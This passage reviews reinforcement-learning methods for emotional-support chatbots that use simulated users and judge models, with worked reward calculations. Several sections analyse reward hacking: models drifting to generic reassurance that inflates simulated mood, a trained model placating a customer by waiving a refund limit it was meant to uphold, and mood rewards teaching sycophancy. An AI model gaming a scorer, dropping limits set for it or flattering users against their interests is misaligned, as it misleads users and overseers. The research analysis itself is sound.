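PPDPP gives its judge no standard for what counts as "better." Hong and colleagues put ten finished conversations in their judge's prompt as reference points, each with the seeker's own ratings, from 1 to 5, of their negative emotion before and after. The judge then receives a new conversation with its starting rating and predicts the final one.

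This ties the scale to what real people reported. But if the examples resemble ESConv, where intensity fell by about two points on average, a judge that always subtracted two would often be close, whatever the supporter had said.

PPDPP is also limited to eight strategies. In *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and Wang (2025) argue that predefined strategies work poorly in complex situations, and they train the language model to write supportive replies directly. The reward in their method, RLFF-ESC, depends on simulated future outcomes of the conversation, according to *EmoLLM* (2026).

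A reward based on the simulated user's mood later in the conversation can give credit for a question that doesn't help right away, as CheerBots' reward over three turns can. But that mood also depends on everything both sides write after the question. Averaging the reward over several simulated continuations of the same reply would reduce the effect of chance, but it would not correct any tendency of the simulated user to cheer up too easily.

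### A simulated seeker that reports its own mood

In PPDPP, the patient and the judge have separate prompts. Wang and colleagues combined the two roles in RLVER, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their simulated user comes from SAGE, a framework for testing the social abilities of language models, and normally runs on DeepSeek-V3.

The simulator first generates a person's age, occupation, hobbies and way of speaking from a personality trait and three sentences of everyday conversation. It then receives an event, such as wanting to leave a partner, and a hidden aim. It uses these to write the story behind the event, including solutions the person has already tried. It also specifies which kinds of reply will raise or lower the person's mood, so part of the scoring is set before the conversation starts.

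The 500 training users divide almost evenly among eight hidden aims.

| What the simulated user is looking for | Training users |
|---|---|
| Agreement that the user is not at fault | 66 |
| Guidance in self-reflection | 66 |
| Critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| Deep empathy, not simply comfort | 64 |
| Attentive listening | 63 |
| Analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
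| Advice that helps with the difficulty | 58 |
| Sincere praise for specific actions | 57 |

After each reply, the simulator assesses what the reply expresses, whether it serves the hidden aim, and what the user is thinking and feeling. It then chooses a change between −10 and +10, which a program adds to a running score from 0 to 100. The simulator then writes the user's next message in a mood that matches the score. The message may hint at what the user needs but may not reveal the aim. At 100 the user says thanks and goodbye, and at a very low score the user breaks off the conversation.

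Suppose a simulated user with a mood score of 50 out of 100 wants to understand why a friend stopped calling. The reply "You're so strong!" might raise the score by 1, while "Could she have been embarrassed about the money?" might raise it by 8 (both numbers are invented). If the conversation ended there, the reward would be 0.51 for the first reply or 0.58 for the second.

The reward for the whole conversation is the simulated user's final mood score, not the change in mood, although Wang and colleagues also define a score for each turn. If all users start from the same score, the final score and the change rank conversations in the same order. Other work, such as *MICA* (2026), tries to divide the credit among turns.

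They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, with two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) resembles REINFORCE with a baseline but also limits how much one update can change the probability of an output, which makes training more stable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts from the same starting point, in this case four, and uses their average as the baseline:

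advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

If four conversations receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. The best conversation then has an advantage of about 1.34 and the worst about −1.34. Training makes the replies in the best conversation more likely and those in the worst less likely.

Each algorithm was used to train one version of the model that replied directly and another that had to write out its thinking first. The second version received no reward when its output did not follow the required format.

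### What "verifiable" means when a model produces the score

The word "verifiable" in the name RLVER comes from reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming. In those fields, a program can check an answer without relying on anyone's opinion, by comparing it with a known solution or running the code against tests.

In RLVER, readers can check the simulator's written reasoning. Wang and colleagues also describe the scores as deterministic, so the same conversation should always get the same score. A traceable and repeatable score can still be wrong, and there is no known answer to how an invented person feels against which to check it. The same model chooses the score and writes the explanation, so a reader can only judge whether a person might plausibly react that way. If the simulator overvalued praise, it could do so consistently and give a reasonable explanation each time.

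They also hope the design will prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. They first argue that ordinary reward models are opaque, while the simulator gives reasons for its scores. Those reasons help researchers who inspect them after training, but the policy receives only the score. The simulator is also a neural network and makes errors that the policy can exploit.

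The second argument, that a wide range of users prevents the model from exploiting one shared preference, is stronger. A model that praises everyone should fail with a user who wants critical analysis. But this protection works only if the simulated user's mood doesn't improve until they get what they are supposed to want.

### Results and signs of shortcuts

Wang and colleagues tested the models on 100 new simulated users with the same eight aims. A conversation counted as a success if the score reached 100 and as a failure if it ended below 10. They also tested everyday chat, using the same framework with different aims.

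| Model | Support score | Success | Failure | Everyday chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, thinking first | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thinking first | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |

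The best version gained 66 points in emotional support and nearly matched GPT-4o, a much larger model. In everyday chat it gained 24 points and remained 19 points behind GPT-4o, so much of what it learned seems specific to the kind of user it trained with.

Training did little harm to other abilities. The best version's score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 on a mathematics test and from 70.4 to 68.6 on following instructions, but rose from 26.7 to 28.0 on programming.

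The learning curves show that the best model's replies grew longer only after its emotion score had already risen, which suggests that longer replies did not cause the rise. However, Wang and colleagues report that models trained without the thinking step tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you" or "You're not alone." These models still scored 61.7 and 68.3, up from 13.3. If their description is accurate, a model can greatly improve its score while giving support that hardly depends on the user's situation.

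*PEER* (2025) attributes the same problem to reinforcement learning in general, since maximizing a reward makes replies less varied and pushes them toward repetitive templates. RLVER addresses it with its thinking step, which Wang and colleagues credit with more varied language, and with an extra training term that favors diverse outputs. *PEER* also has the model reason about the seeker's problem, the seeker's emotional state and the best strategy before replying.

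The strategies the models learned give another reason for caution. A language model labeled each reply by strategy, and the shares of praise and deep empathy rose sharply over training, with deep empathy rising about eightfold in the best model. Advice and problem analysis stayed rare. Wang and colleagues see this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. Yet half of the 500 training users wanted analysis or advice (184) or help with self-reflection (66). Either the models often failed these users or the simulator rewarded warmth in place of what they wanted. The labels may also miss some help, because the five reported categories don't include questions, which are a natural way to prompt reflection.

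A comparison with a harder simulator supports the idea that warmth was often enough. According to the appendix, the ordinary simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when a reply doesn't address its aim. The harder one's mood improves only when a reply addresses that aim, and it reveals less about what the user feels. When both were tested on the same replies, the ordinary simulator's mood rose after 52.4 percent and the harder one's after 33.1 percent.

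| Training user (PPO, thinking first) | Score with ordinary test users | Score with harder test users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Harder | 66.4 | 44.7 |

The best model lost about 20 points when its simulated users became harder to please. Any model would probably lose some points, and the amount of the training gain that remained is hard to judge without the untrained model's score on the harder test.

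Training with the harder user instead made the model worse on both tests, probably because, as Wang and colleagues also suggest, a model that almost never gets a good reaction early in training has little to learn from. Without the thinking step, training with the harder user raised the ordinary score only to 19.8. Starting with an easy user and making the user stricter as the model improves might avoid this problem.

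### Scoring the reply without asking the seeker

*ESCRAG-R1* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated seeker only to prepare training data. During reinforcement learning, a scoring model rates each reply without a seeker's response to it. The ratings are based on preference labels that another language model produced beforehand.

They collected these preferences in three steps:

1. A language model plays the client in conversations based on ESConv.
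2. At a given point, three other models each infer the stage of counseling, the client's state and a suitable strategy. A selection process keeps one good and one poor line of reasoning, and GPT-4o writes a reply from each.
3. GPT-5 rates both replies from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The pair is kept only if one reply is at least as good on all seven and better on at least three.

Three criteria reflect the client's point of view: emotional impact, empathy without lecturing, and trust and collaboration with the counselor. Two cover the counselor's reasoning and use of theory, and the last two cover whether the reply suits the client and addresses the main problem. Only emotional impact directly measures whether the client feels better, and it also covers feeling validated and understood. A reply can win without doing better on emotional impact.

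The 3,667 remaining pairs train the scoring model with the loss

−log σ(preferred score − rejected score) + 0.01 × (preferred score + rejected score)²

where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores of 1 and −1 give a difference of 2, a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. Scores of 3 and 1 have the same difference, but the second term adds 0.16. It keeps the scores centered near zero.

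The reward for a new reply is

reward = preference score + format score

The format score is 1 if the model writes its reasoning and reply in the required layout and 0 otherwise. It has the same weight as the preference score, and there is no separate term for mood. In practice, differences in reward probably come almost entirely from the preference score. Liu and colleagues use GRPO, which compares candidates with one another, so the format score matters only when some candidates follow the layout and others don't. The model has already learned the layout from 500 examples before reinforcement learning begins.

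ESCRAG-R1 writes a draft, uses it to look up three similar examples among the preferred replies, and then revises the draft into its final reply. It does this during training as well as afterward, so that it can learn from the reward how to use the examples.

GPT-5 then scored the results on the same seven criteria it had used to choose the training pairs. ESCRAG-R1 averaged 8.63, slightly above the 8.59 of GPT-4o with the same kind of examples. GPT-4o was marginally ahead on emotional impact, 8.79 to 8.74. ESCRAG-R1's largest advantage was in avoiding lecturing, where it scored 9.60 to GPT-4o's 8.96.

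Reinforcement learning wasn't the main source of improvement either. In a smaller version of the model, imitating the 500 examples raised the average score from 7.12 to 8.14, and the later steps raised it to 8.50.

Human judges rated ESCRAG-R1 more favorably. Three students with backgrounds in psychology compared anonymous replies in 100 conversations, and ESCRAG-R1 won 57 comparisons against GPT-4o and 54 against PsyLLM, a model built for counseling. The students applied GPT-5's criteria to other people's conversations, so their preferences support those criteria more than they show that seekers felt better.

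One published example shows what those criteria can reward. A client asks whether to keep spending time with friends whose jokes are hurtful. A version trained without the retrieved examples asks what boundaries the client might want to set and how to approach the group. The full system instead acknowledges the hurt, invites the client to say more and adds, "Remember, you're not alone in this." Liu and colleagues count this as an improvement because it avoids premature advice, which GPT-5's criterion on lecturing also penalizes. But the client had asked a direct question, and the reassurance resembles the generic wording that RLVER's thinking step was meant to prevent.

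A model can't learn from a single total which of these qualities raised or lowered its score. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Listening to the Echo* that numerical rewards therefore carry too little information, and they combine these rewards with verbal feedback about the user's reaction.

### Whether simulated moods follow real ones

Training on a simulated user's mood helps people only if their own moods would respond similarly. Wang and colleagues cite a relationship questionnaire and ratings of empathy in individual messages in support of their simulator. Both are closer to measures of feeling understood than of feeling better, and someone can feel fully understood but still be miserable.

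In *EmoHarbor*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user with three parts. A "thinker" tracks the user's thoughts, emotions and goals, a "talker" writes the messages, and an "evaluator" rates the conversation from the user's point of view. They argue that the same reply can affect people differently. After a failed presentation, "Don't be too hard on yourself" may encourage one person, but a perfectionist may hear it as dismissing their sense of responsibility.

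To check the evaluator, they recruited 50 people who each had a personal problem to discuss. Each participant talked to up to five language models, for at least ten turns each, without knowing which was which. Participants rated every conversation on ten qualities, including whether it had improved their mood. This produced 183 usable conversations. Four language models then rated the same conversations with different amounts of information about the user. The table shows how closely their ratings of mood improvement correlated with the participants' own (1 would be perfect agreement).

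| Judge | Conversation only | With the user's profile | With profile and internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Every judge matched people's ratings more closely when given information about the user. This favors RLVER's detailed personas over judges like PPDPP's, which receive little beyond the conversation and a short description. Even the best correlation, 0.61, accounts for only about 37 percent of the variation in people's ratings (0.61²). The participants had to be psychologically stable and familiar with language models, so the figures may not hold for people in greater distress.

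The test is easier than a simulator's task in training. These judges read conversations in which a real person had written the user's messages, which contain clues about how the person felt. In RLVER, the simulator has to generate the user's reaction as well as score it. Ye and colleagues compared simulated conversations for how human they seemed, not for how accurate the moods were. Judges preferred the full simulator to one with a simpler profile in 64 percent of comparisons.

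Simulated users in studies of other tasks are overly cooperative. If simulated seekers are too, their moods will probably rise too easily. Designers can correct particular cases. In *TEA-Bench*, for instance, Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the simulated seeker express doubt whenever a separate check finds that the supporter has made up a fact. Such a rule covers only the fault it was written for, and empty reassurance is harder to detect than an invented address.

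A stricter test would build a simulated copy of each person who has talked to a supporter, give the copy the same replies, and compare its mood with the person's after every turn. The comparison would need to be made within each person because GRPO subtracts the group's average, so training depends on whether the simulator gives higher scores to better replies for the same user. A correlation across 183 conversations can come partly from differences between people, since some have milder problems or give higher ratings to everything. *EmoHarbor*'s participants rated an average of between three and four conversations each, so its data could already show whether a judge ranks one person's conversations in the order that person did.

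## Rewarding single turns and changing the criteria during a conversation

RLVER's reward is the simulated user's mood at the end of the conversation, so every reply gets the same credit. If one good question and four empty reassurances lead to a high score, training makes all five more likely. Working out how much each step contributed to a later result is called the credit assignment problem.

### Which reply deserves the credit

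Suppose a seeker's mood starts at 40 out of 100. The supporter's first two questions lead the seeker to describe something painful, so the seeker's mood drops before it rises.

| Turn | Supporter's reply | Mood afterwards | End score | Change | Discounted future changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what happened | 36 | 55 | −4 | 9.8 |
| 2 | Asks what hurt most | 34 | 55 | −2 | 15.3 |
| 3 | Describes the feeling | 42 | 55 | +8 | 19.3 |
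| 4 | Suggests a first step | 50 | 55 | +8 | 12.5 |
| 5 | Encourages | 55 | 55 | +5 | 5.0 |

The last column adds the current change to all later ones, with each turn counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. For turn 1, this gives −4 + 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × 8 + 0.73 × 8 + 0.66 × 5, or about 9.8.

Every reply in a conversation gets the same end score. If good opening questions lead to better endings on average, training will eventually favor them, but only after many conversations. Rewarding the change per turn gives quicker feedback but penalizes both questions. Rewarding discounted future changes gives the questions credit but can't show that they caused the later improvement. If the first reply had been tactless and later replies had repaired the damage, its row could look the same.

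*MICA* combines the last two measures. A language model tracks how much the user still needs to be understood, to have their feelings accepted and to regain a sense of control. *MICA* treats these three needs as the coordinates of a point and rewards a reply by how much it reduces the point's distance from zero. For example, a reply that moves the user from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0) shortens the distance from 5 to 3 and earns a reward of 2.

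For each user, MICA samples several conversations. It compares each reply's discounted future rewards with those of replies at the same turn in the other conversations, and the reply's immediate reward with those of all replies across the sampled conversations. A weighted average of the two comparisons determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the reply. If other openings led to larger gains, the first comparison scores the tactless remark below average despite the later recovery.

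On EMPA, a benchmark with simulated users, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 68.9 before training. It scored 73.6 after training with GRPO, 78.3 with a variant of REINFORCE that used the per-turn rewards, and 84.2 with MICA. Considering both immediate and later effects therefore seems to help, at least with these simulated users.

### A simulated user who is hard to win over

A per-turn reward is only as good as the simulator's reaction to each reply. RLVER's ordinary simulator could respond positively to general encouragement. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules for its simulator.

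EIBench has 2,009 training scenarios and 213 test scenarios. About a quarter concern emotional support, and the others involve resisting pressure from a user ("defense"), regaining trust after a mistake ("repair") and getting to know someone ("charm"). The simulator keeps two scores from 0 to 100, called anger and trust in its instructions. In support scenarios, the anger score stands for sadness or despair, and the trust score stands for feeling heard and safe. A reply can therefore calm someone without gaining their trust, or the reverse.

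After each reply, the simulator writes a short assessment and chooses how much each score changes.

| Change in points | Typical reason |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | The reply acknowledges the concern in general terms, or makes a small mistake |
| 3 to 5 | The reply deals with the user's actual concern, or clearly mishandles it |
| 6 to 8 | The reply shifts the user's attitude, usually after several good turns if the change is positive |
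| 8 to 10 | Rare cases, such as an insult or a sudden realization |

Under the instructions, one kind sentence shouldn't cause a large improvement. Repeating a strategy should work less well after the second or third use, and lecturing and overlong replies should lower the scores. When anger is above 60, only concrete help with the user's situation should reduce it. Some scenarios add stricter rules, such as one in which a user who wants a friend to take sides in a quarrel must not soften during the first three or four turns, whatever the friend says. During those turns, even an excellent reply can do little more than avoid making things worse.

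A final score compares the user's state with three reference points for each scenario: the start (0), a realistic success (+1) and a clear failure (−1). Anger and trust count equally. If anger starts at 80 and the success point is 30, a final anger of 55 gives an anger score of 0.5. With a trust score of 0.3, the total is 0.4. Training conversations last at most eight turns, so lowering anger by 5 points with every reply would only bring it to 40, an anger score of 0.8. To reach 30, some replies must lower it by more than 5 points.

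During training, each reply also gets a reward for its immediate effect:

turn reward = ½ × (fall in anger) / 100 + ½ × (rise in trust) / 100

Zhu and colleagues add this to GRPO's usual comparison between conversations:

credit for a reply = (conversation's normalized result) + 15 × (turn reward − average turn reward in that conversation)

Subtracting the average makes the second part add up to zero over a conversation, so it moves credit between replies without changing the conversation's total. The factor of 15 is needed because turn rewards usually differ by only a few hundredths, while the normalized results differ by about 1.

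This method can still penalize a useful question. Suppose anger falls and trust rises by the amounts in the "Change" column of the five-turn example. The turn rewards are −0.04, −0.02, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.05, with an average of 0.03. For the first question, the second part of the formula is 15 × (−0.04 − 0.03), or −1.05. If the whole conversation did one standard deviation better than the others, the first part is +1, so the question's total credit is −0.05. Training would make the question slightly less likely, even though it opened a successful conversation.

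Per-turn credit still made a large difference in their experiments with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. The table gives final scores multiplied by 100.

| Training | Support | Defense | Repair | Charm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −43.3 | −21.4 | −35.9 | +14.6 | −22.4 |
| Final result only | −6.2 | −16.0 | −14.1 | +22.6 | −4.9 |
| With turn rewards, average not subtracted | +23.6 | −2.0 | +7.8 | +14.2 | +10.0 |
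| Full method | +43.5 | +0.2 | +15.6 | +37.8 | +22.4 |

In one defense scenario, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, despite a 14-day limit. The untrained model kept repeating the rule. The trained model asked what had gone wrong, then offered a credit and promised to request a fix. The simulated customer ended much calmer. However, the score depends only on anger and trust, not on whether the model kept to the limits it was supposed to defend.

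Qwen3-Max simulated the reactions in both training and this test. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced it in the test, the trained model averaged +16.6, so most of the gain carried over. On SAGE, the framework that supplied RLVER's simulated users, the trained model's score rose from 16.3 to 28.7, far below the 79.2 of RLVER's best model. The two SAGE tests may not have been identical, but the gap again suggests that models adapt to the simulator they train with.

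Zhu and colleagues also had 42 annotators take the user's role, chat with two anonymous models side by side and choose the one that handled the situation better, partly by whether it left them feeling calmer or more understood. The resulting ranking of 15 existing models, based on 4,416 comparisons, had a correlation of 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's ranking. The annotators did not test the trained models. Agreement on the ranking of 15 quite different models also doesn't show that the simulator scores individual replies correctly, which per-turn training requires. Each simulator ranked its own model higher than the other simulator did. Qwen3-Max put itself third, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro put it eleventh.

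### Estimating where a strategy leads

A more expensive way to value an early reply is to try several alternatives and simulate what follows. Hong and colleagues had already regenerated the rest of a conversation after changing one message. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, do this systematically. Their system, AFlow, starts from 1,500 conversations in ESConv and a similar dataset, ExTES, and uses three language models to play the seeker, the supporter and a judge. It builds a tree of possible conversations by repeating four steps:

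1. A program picks one of eight strategies, favoring those that have led to high scores or that it has rarely tried.
2. The supporter writes a reply using that strategy, and the seeker answers.
3. The models continue the conversation for up to three more turns, and the judge scores the supporter's replies.
4. The average of these later scores updates the estimated value of each choice that led there.

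The judge rates each reply from 1 to 5 on empathy, quality of information, naturalness and choice of strategy. The first three have a weight of 0.1 and the last has 0.2:

turn score = (0.1 × empathy + 0.1 × information + 0.1 × naturalness + 0.2 × strategy) / 2.5

Ratings of 4, 3, 5 and 4 give an attempt a value of 0.8. None of the four ratings measures the seeker's mood, and the judge scores each reply before the seeker has answered it. The seeker's reaction matters mainly because it becomes part of the conversation the judge uses to rate the next reply. It directly affects the value only when the seeker leaves early, for example because the supporter sounds generic, in which case the attempt's value is zero.

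As printed, the formula calculates a strategy's value from the scores of later replies, excluding the score of the reply that used it. A question that earns a moderate score can therefore have a high value if it makes better replies possible later. This handles the dip in the five-turn example better than EIBench's immediate rewards do.

To turn these values into training, Zou and colleagues treat the tree like a river that divides into branches. Each point in a conversation has a flow, calculated by multiplying its estimated value from the search by a second value that the model learns. The probability of taking a path should equal the share of the flow that reaches its end:

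P(strategies from point m to point n) = flow(n) / flow(m)

Suppose a flow of 1.0 reaches a point where the supporter can ask a question or make a suggestion, and 0.6 continues through the question. The model should ask the question 60 percent of the time. If 0.45 then continues through reassurance, the probability of a question followed by reassurance should be 0.45. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the model's probability and the target probability, summed over every stretch of a conversation. A conversation with eight choices has 36 such stretches, so the model gets much more feedback than from one final score. A second loss trains the model to assign a higher value to the better of two strategies at the same point.

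With this objective, the model learns to use several good strategies in proportion to their value, instead of always choosing the best one. That may prevent repetitive support, but it can also favor a strategy because it leads to more endings, not better ones. In the exact solution that Zou and colleagues derive, a strategy's probability depends on the total reward of all the endings it leads to. If a question leads to four endings with a reward of 0.6 each and a suggestion leads to two with a reward of 0.9 each, the question's probability is 2.4 / 4.2, or 57 percent, although the suggestion's endings are better. The search explores promising branches more often, which should reduce this problem.

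On ESConv, AFlow chose strategies with an F1 of 63.6, compared with 60.5 for the next best system. Removing the flow objective lowered its F1 to 55.1. These scores measure only agreement with reference strategies.

Human judgments are more useful here. Five annotators with training or experience in counseling compared anonymous replies in 100 conversations. By majority vote, they preferred AFlow to GPT-4o in 48.5 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 16.3 percent, with the rest tied. AFlow also beat two systems built for emotional support, ESCoT by 58.8 to 16.0 percent and EmoDynamiX by 54.5 to 17.0 percent. The annotators did not compare AFlow with a version trained without the flow objective. Before each reply, AFlow makes 12 extra model calls to simulate how the conversation might continue, so its advantage may come from this planning as well as from training.

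Zou and colleagues prove that more simulations make AFlow less likely to rank two strategies in the wrong order. They caution that this result holds only for value as their simulator and judge define it, and that the proof can't establish whether that definition is right.

AFlow assigns one strategy to each reply, but people sometimes use several. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) found that 17.7 percent of supporters' turns in ESConv use at least two strategies. Their reward measures how closely a model's sequence of strategies matches the human supporter's. If the supporter shared an experience, offered reassurance and asked a question, a model that only reassured and asked would score 0.67, because it missed one of the three strategies. One version can also earn a point for stopping at the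 right time. In that version, reinforcement learning raised exact matches from 29.6 to 33.5 percent. The reward doesn't account for mood or the wording of the reply, so it rewards imitation more than good support. But the paper shows that one reply can be both comforting and forward-looking, which a single label would miss.

### Criteria that change with the seeker's needs

AFlow's judge uses the same four ratings and weights throughout a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* argues that fixed criteria don't match how support works, because a person may first need reassurance, then help understanding what happened, and then practical guidance. A fixed weight on advice can reward it before the person is ready or undervalue it when the person asks for it. PEGE and SUPPORTER changed their priorities with the turn number, but used the same schedule for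 every seeker.

The paper's method, CARE, writes new criteria before each reply. They fall under three headings:

- cognitive empathy, which means understanding the user's situation and perhaps offering another way to see it
- affective empathy, which means recognizing and accepting the user's feelings
- proactive empathy, which means helping the user act

A model reads the conversation, gives each heading a weight, and writes specific criteria under it. The weights add up to 1. A second model scores each candidate reply on these criteria, and the reward is

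reward = Σ (weight of the heading) × (average score on its criteria)

In one of the paper's examples, a parent sees a son's withdrawal as their own failure, and CARE weights affective empathy at 0.45, cognitive empathy at 0.30 and proactive empathy at 0.25. In another, a user has a leaking pipe and a brother who won't help, and CARE swaps the affective and proactive weights. The table shows how these weights would rank two invented replies.

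| Reply | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive | Total for the parent | Total for the pipe | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Practical | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

With equal weights, the practical reply would win in both conversations.

The researchers trained the model that writes the criteria in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,500 sets of criteria that a language model had written for conversations from ESConv and another dataset, MINT. The supporters' strategies guided the weights, with a question counting as cognitive empathy, reassurance as affective and a suggestion as proactive. The model then learned from 2,800 pairs of replies. In each pair, three people had voted on the better reply. The model earned more reward when its criteria led the scoring model to rate the preferred reply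 higher. A smaller reward encouraged weights that matched the strategies in that reply.

After the first stage of training, cognitive empathy had the highest average weight at every turn. After the second, affective empathy was highest early on, and cognitive empathy overtook it around turn 8. Proactive empathy still had a low average weight, so the final move to practical guidance appears only in particular cases. The conversations used to train the supporter lasted eight turns, so affective empathy had the highest average weight for most of that training.

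To test the trained criteria, the researchers applied them to 166 new pairs of replies. The reply people had preferred scored higher in 59.4 percent of pairs and lower in 29.1 percent, with the rest tied. Before either stage of training, the figures were 49.3 and 36.8 percent.

CARE's reward replaces the rewards in RLVER and MICA. A simulated user still writes the seeker's messages, but its mood no longer counts toward the reward. The main test, SentientBench, still scores the simulated user's emotional state. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, RLVER scored 46.5, and the version with CARE's reward scored 91.4. A model trained on judged quality therefore improved simulated mood more than one trained directly on it. Two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5, also gave CARE much higher scores, though GPT-5.5 was stricter and rated only 30 percent of CARE's conversations as complete successes.

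The researchers also changed parts of the reward to see which mattered.

| Reward | SentientBench score |
|---|---|
| Full CARE | 91.4 |
| New criteria each turn, equal weights | 64.2 |
| New weights each turn, the same six criteria | 41.6 |
| New criteria and weights, without learning from people's preferences | 28.2 |

Changing the weights and changing the criteria both helped, and changing the criteria helped more. But change alone wasn't enough, because the version that changed both without learning from people's preferences did worse than either version that kept one of them fixed. The table doesn't include a version with both fixed, which would be the most direct test of the paper's argument.

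On another benchmark, EQBench3, all three judges gave CARE a higher overall score but a lower warmth rating than both RLVER and MICA. Its replies relied less on advice and paraphrasing than RLVER's, and more on helping users see a situation differently. If these ratings are right, the changing criteria did more than make the model sound kinder.

People also preferred CARE's replies. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology each read 30 conversations and chose among anonymous replies from three models. Excluding ties, they chose CARE's reply 51.5 percent of the time, RLVER's 24.6 percent and MICA's 23.9 percent. They judged single replies, so the result doesn't show whether CARE changes its approach at the right time during a conversation. They also didn't compare CARE with its equal-weight or fixed-criteria versions, so the evidence for changing the criteria still comes from simulated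 users and language-model judges.

### Whether mood is still the target

These methods differ in how much of the reward still depends on the seeker's feelings.

| Method | What earns reward | Effect of the seeker's reaction | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIBench training | Less anger or sadness, more trust | Determines the reward | 15 existing models, not the trained ones |
| AFlow | Four ratings of the supporter's replies | Changes the context for later ratings | Its replies against three other systems |
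| CARE | Criteria written for each turn | Changes the next criteria | Its replies against RLVER and MICA |

EIBench still rewards better mood, along with trust. AFlow and CARE mostly replace mood with a model's judgment of what good support looks like, so their simulated seekers have to write plausible messages but don't have to report mood accurately. A reply can therefore meet every criterion and leave the person no better off. CARE reduces this risk somewhat by learning from people's choices between replies, although the replies were addressed to someone else.

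EIBench's annotators took part in the conversations, which put them closer to the seeker's position, although they were playing a role. The same side-by-side procedure could test CARE's main claim by comparing the full system with the equal-weight version, preferably with people discussing their own problems.

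## Whether rewarding a better mood teaches uncritical agreement

People may feel better after a conversation because the supporter helped them or because the supporter took their side, and a mood reward counts both as success. It might therefore teach sycophancy, which is agreeing with or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that mood rewards lead to sycophancy has four premises:

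1. For at least some users, agreement improves mood sooner than useful disagreement does.
2. Training measures mood before the costs of agreeing appear.
3. The policy tries both kinds of reply, so it can learn which one earns more.
4. Nothing else in the training objective outweighs the advantage of agreeing.

If all four hold, reinforcement learning makes agreement more likely. *Position* (2026), which calls for optimizing language models for well-being, makes a similar argument about training on people's preferences.

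"Agreement" here means endorsing the user's judgment, not acknowledging their feelings. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) separates the two because warm language can do either. "You must have been furious" acknowledges a feeling, while "You were right to shout at her" endorses an action. If the user was wrong to shout, only the second is sycophantic.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a mathematical counterpart to the third premise, which is that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward outputs. For example, if 30 percent of a model's replies are sycophantic but 45 percent of its highest-reward replies are, training should raise the overall share above 30 percent.

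The first premise doesn't have to hold for every user. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agreement adds 0.20 to the reward with users who want validation and subtracts 0.05 with everyone else. A policy that can't tell the two groups apart gains on average from agreeing with everyone if more than 20 percent of users want validation. At 25 percent, the average gain is 0.25 × 0.20 − 0.75 × 0.05, or 0.0125.

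### Testing a mood-rewarded model for sycophancy

Few studies have tested for sycophancy in models trained on a mood reward. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVER's mood reward and simulated users, and set the share of users who privately want validation to 0, 12, 24.6 or 50 percent.

The third figure, RLVER's own share, matches the combined share of its users who want to hear that they are not at fault and those who want sincere praise. If Zhang and colleagues counted both groups as validation-seekers, nearly half of those validation-seekers want praise, which is a milder wish than being told they did nothing wrong.

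The models replied to 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters at fault. Two language models then judged whether each reply endorsed the poster, meaning it said the poster wasn't in the wrong and named no fault. Where two human annotators agreed, the judging models matched them at least 96 percent of the time.

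The model endorsed 34 percent of the at-fault posters before training and 34 to 36 percent after training without validation-seekers. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised endorsement by 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other. At RLVER's share of validation-seekers, these rates imply a rise of about 8 to 11 points, although individual runs varied widely.

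It made little difference whether posters asked for honesty. Averaged over the runs with 24.6 or 50 percent validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 12.7 points when they made no request and by 11.1 points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong.

A model might endorse more people because it can no longer tell who is at fault, or because it has become more willing to endorse anyone. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations with two measures from signal detection theory:

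d′ = z(share of not-at-fault posters endorsed) − z(share of at-fault posters endorsed)

c = −½ × [z(share of not-at-fault posters endorsed) + z(share of at-fault posters endorsed)]

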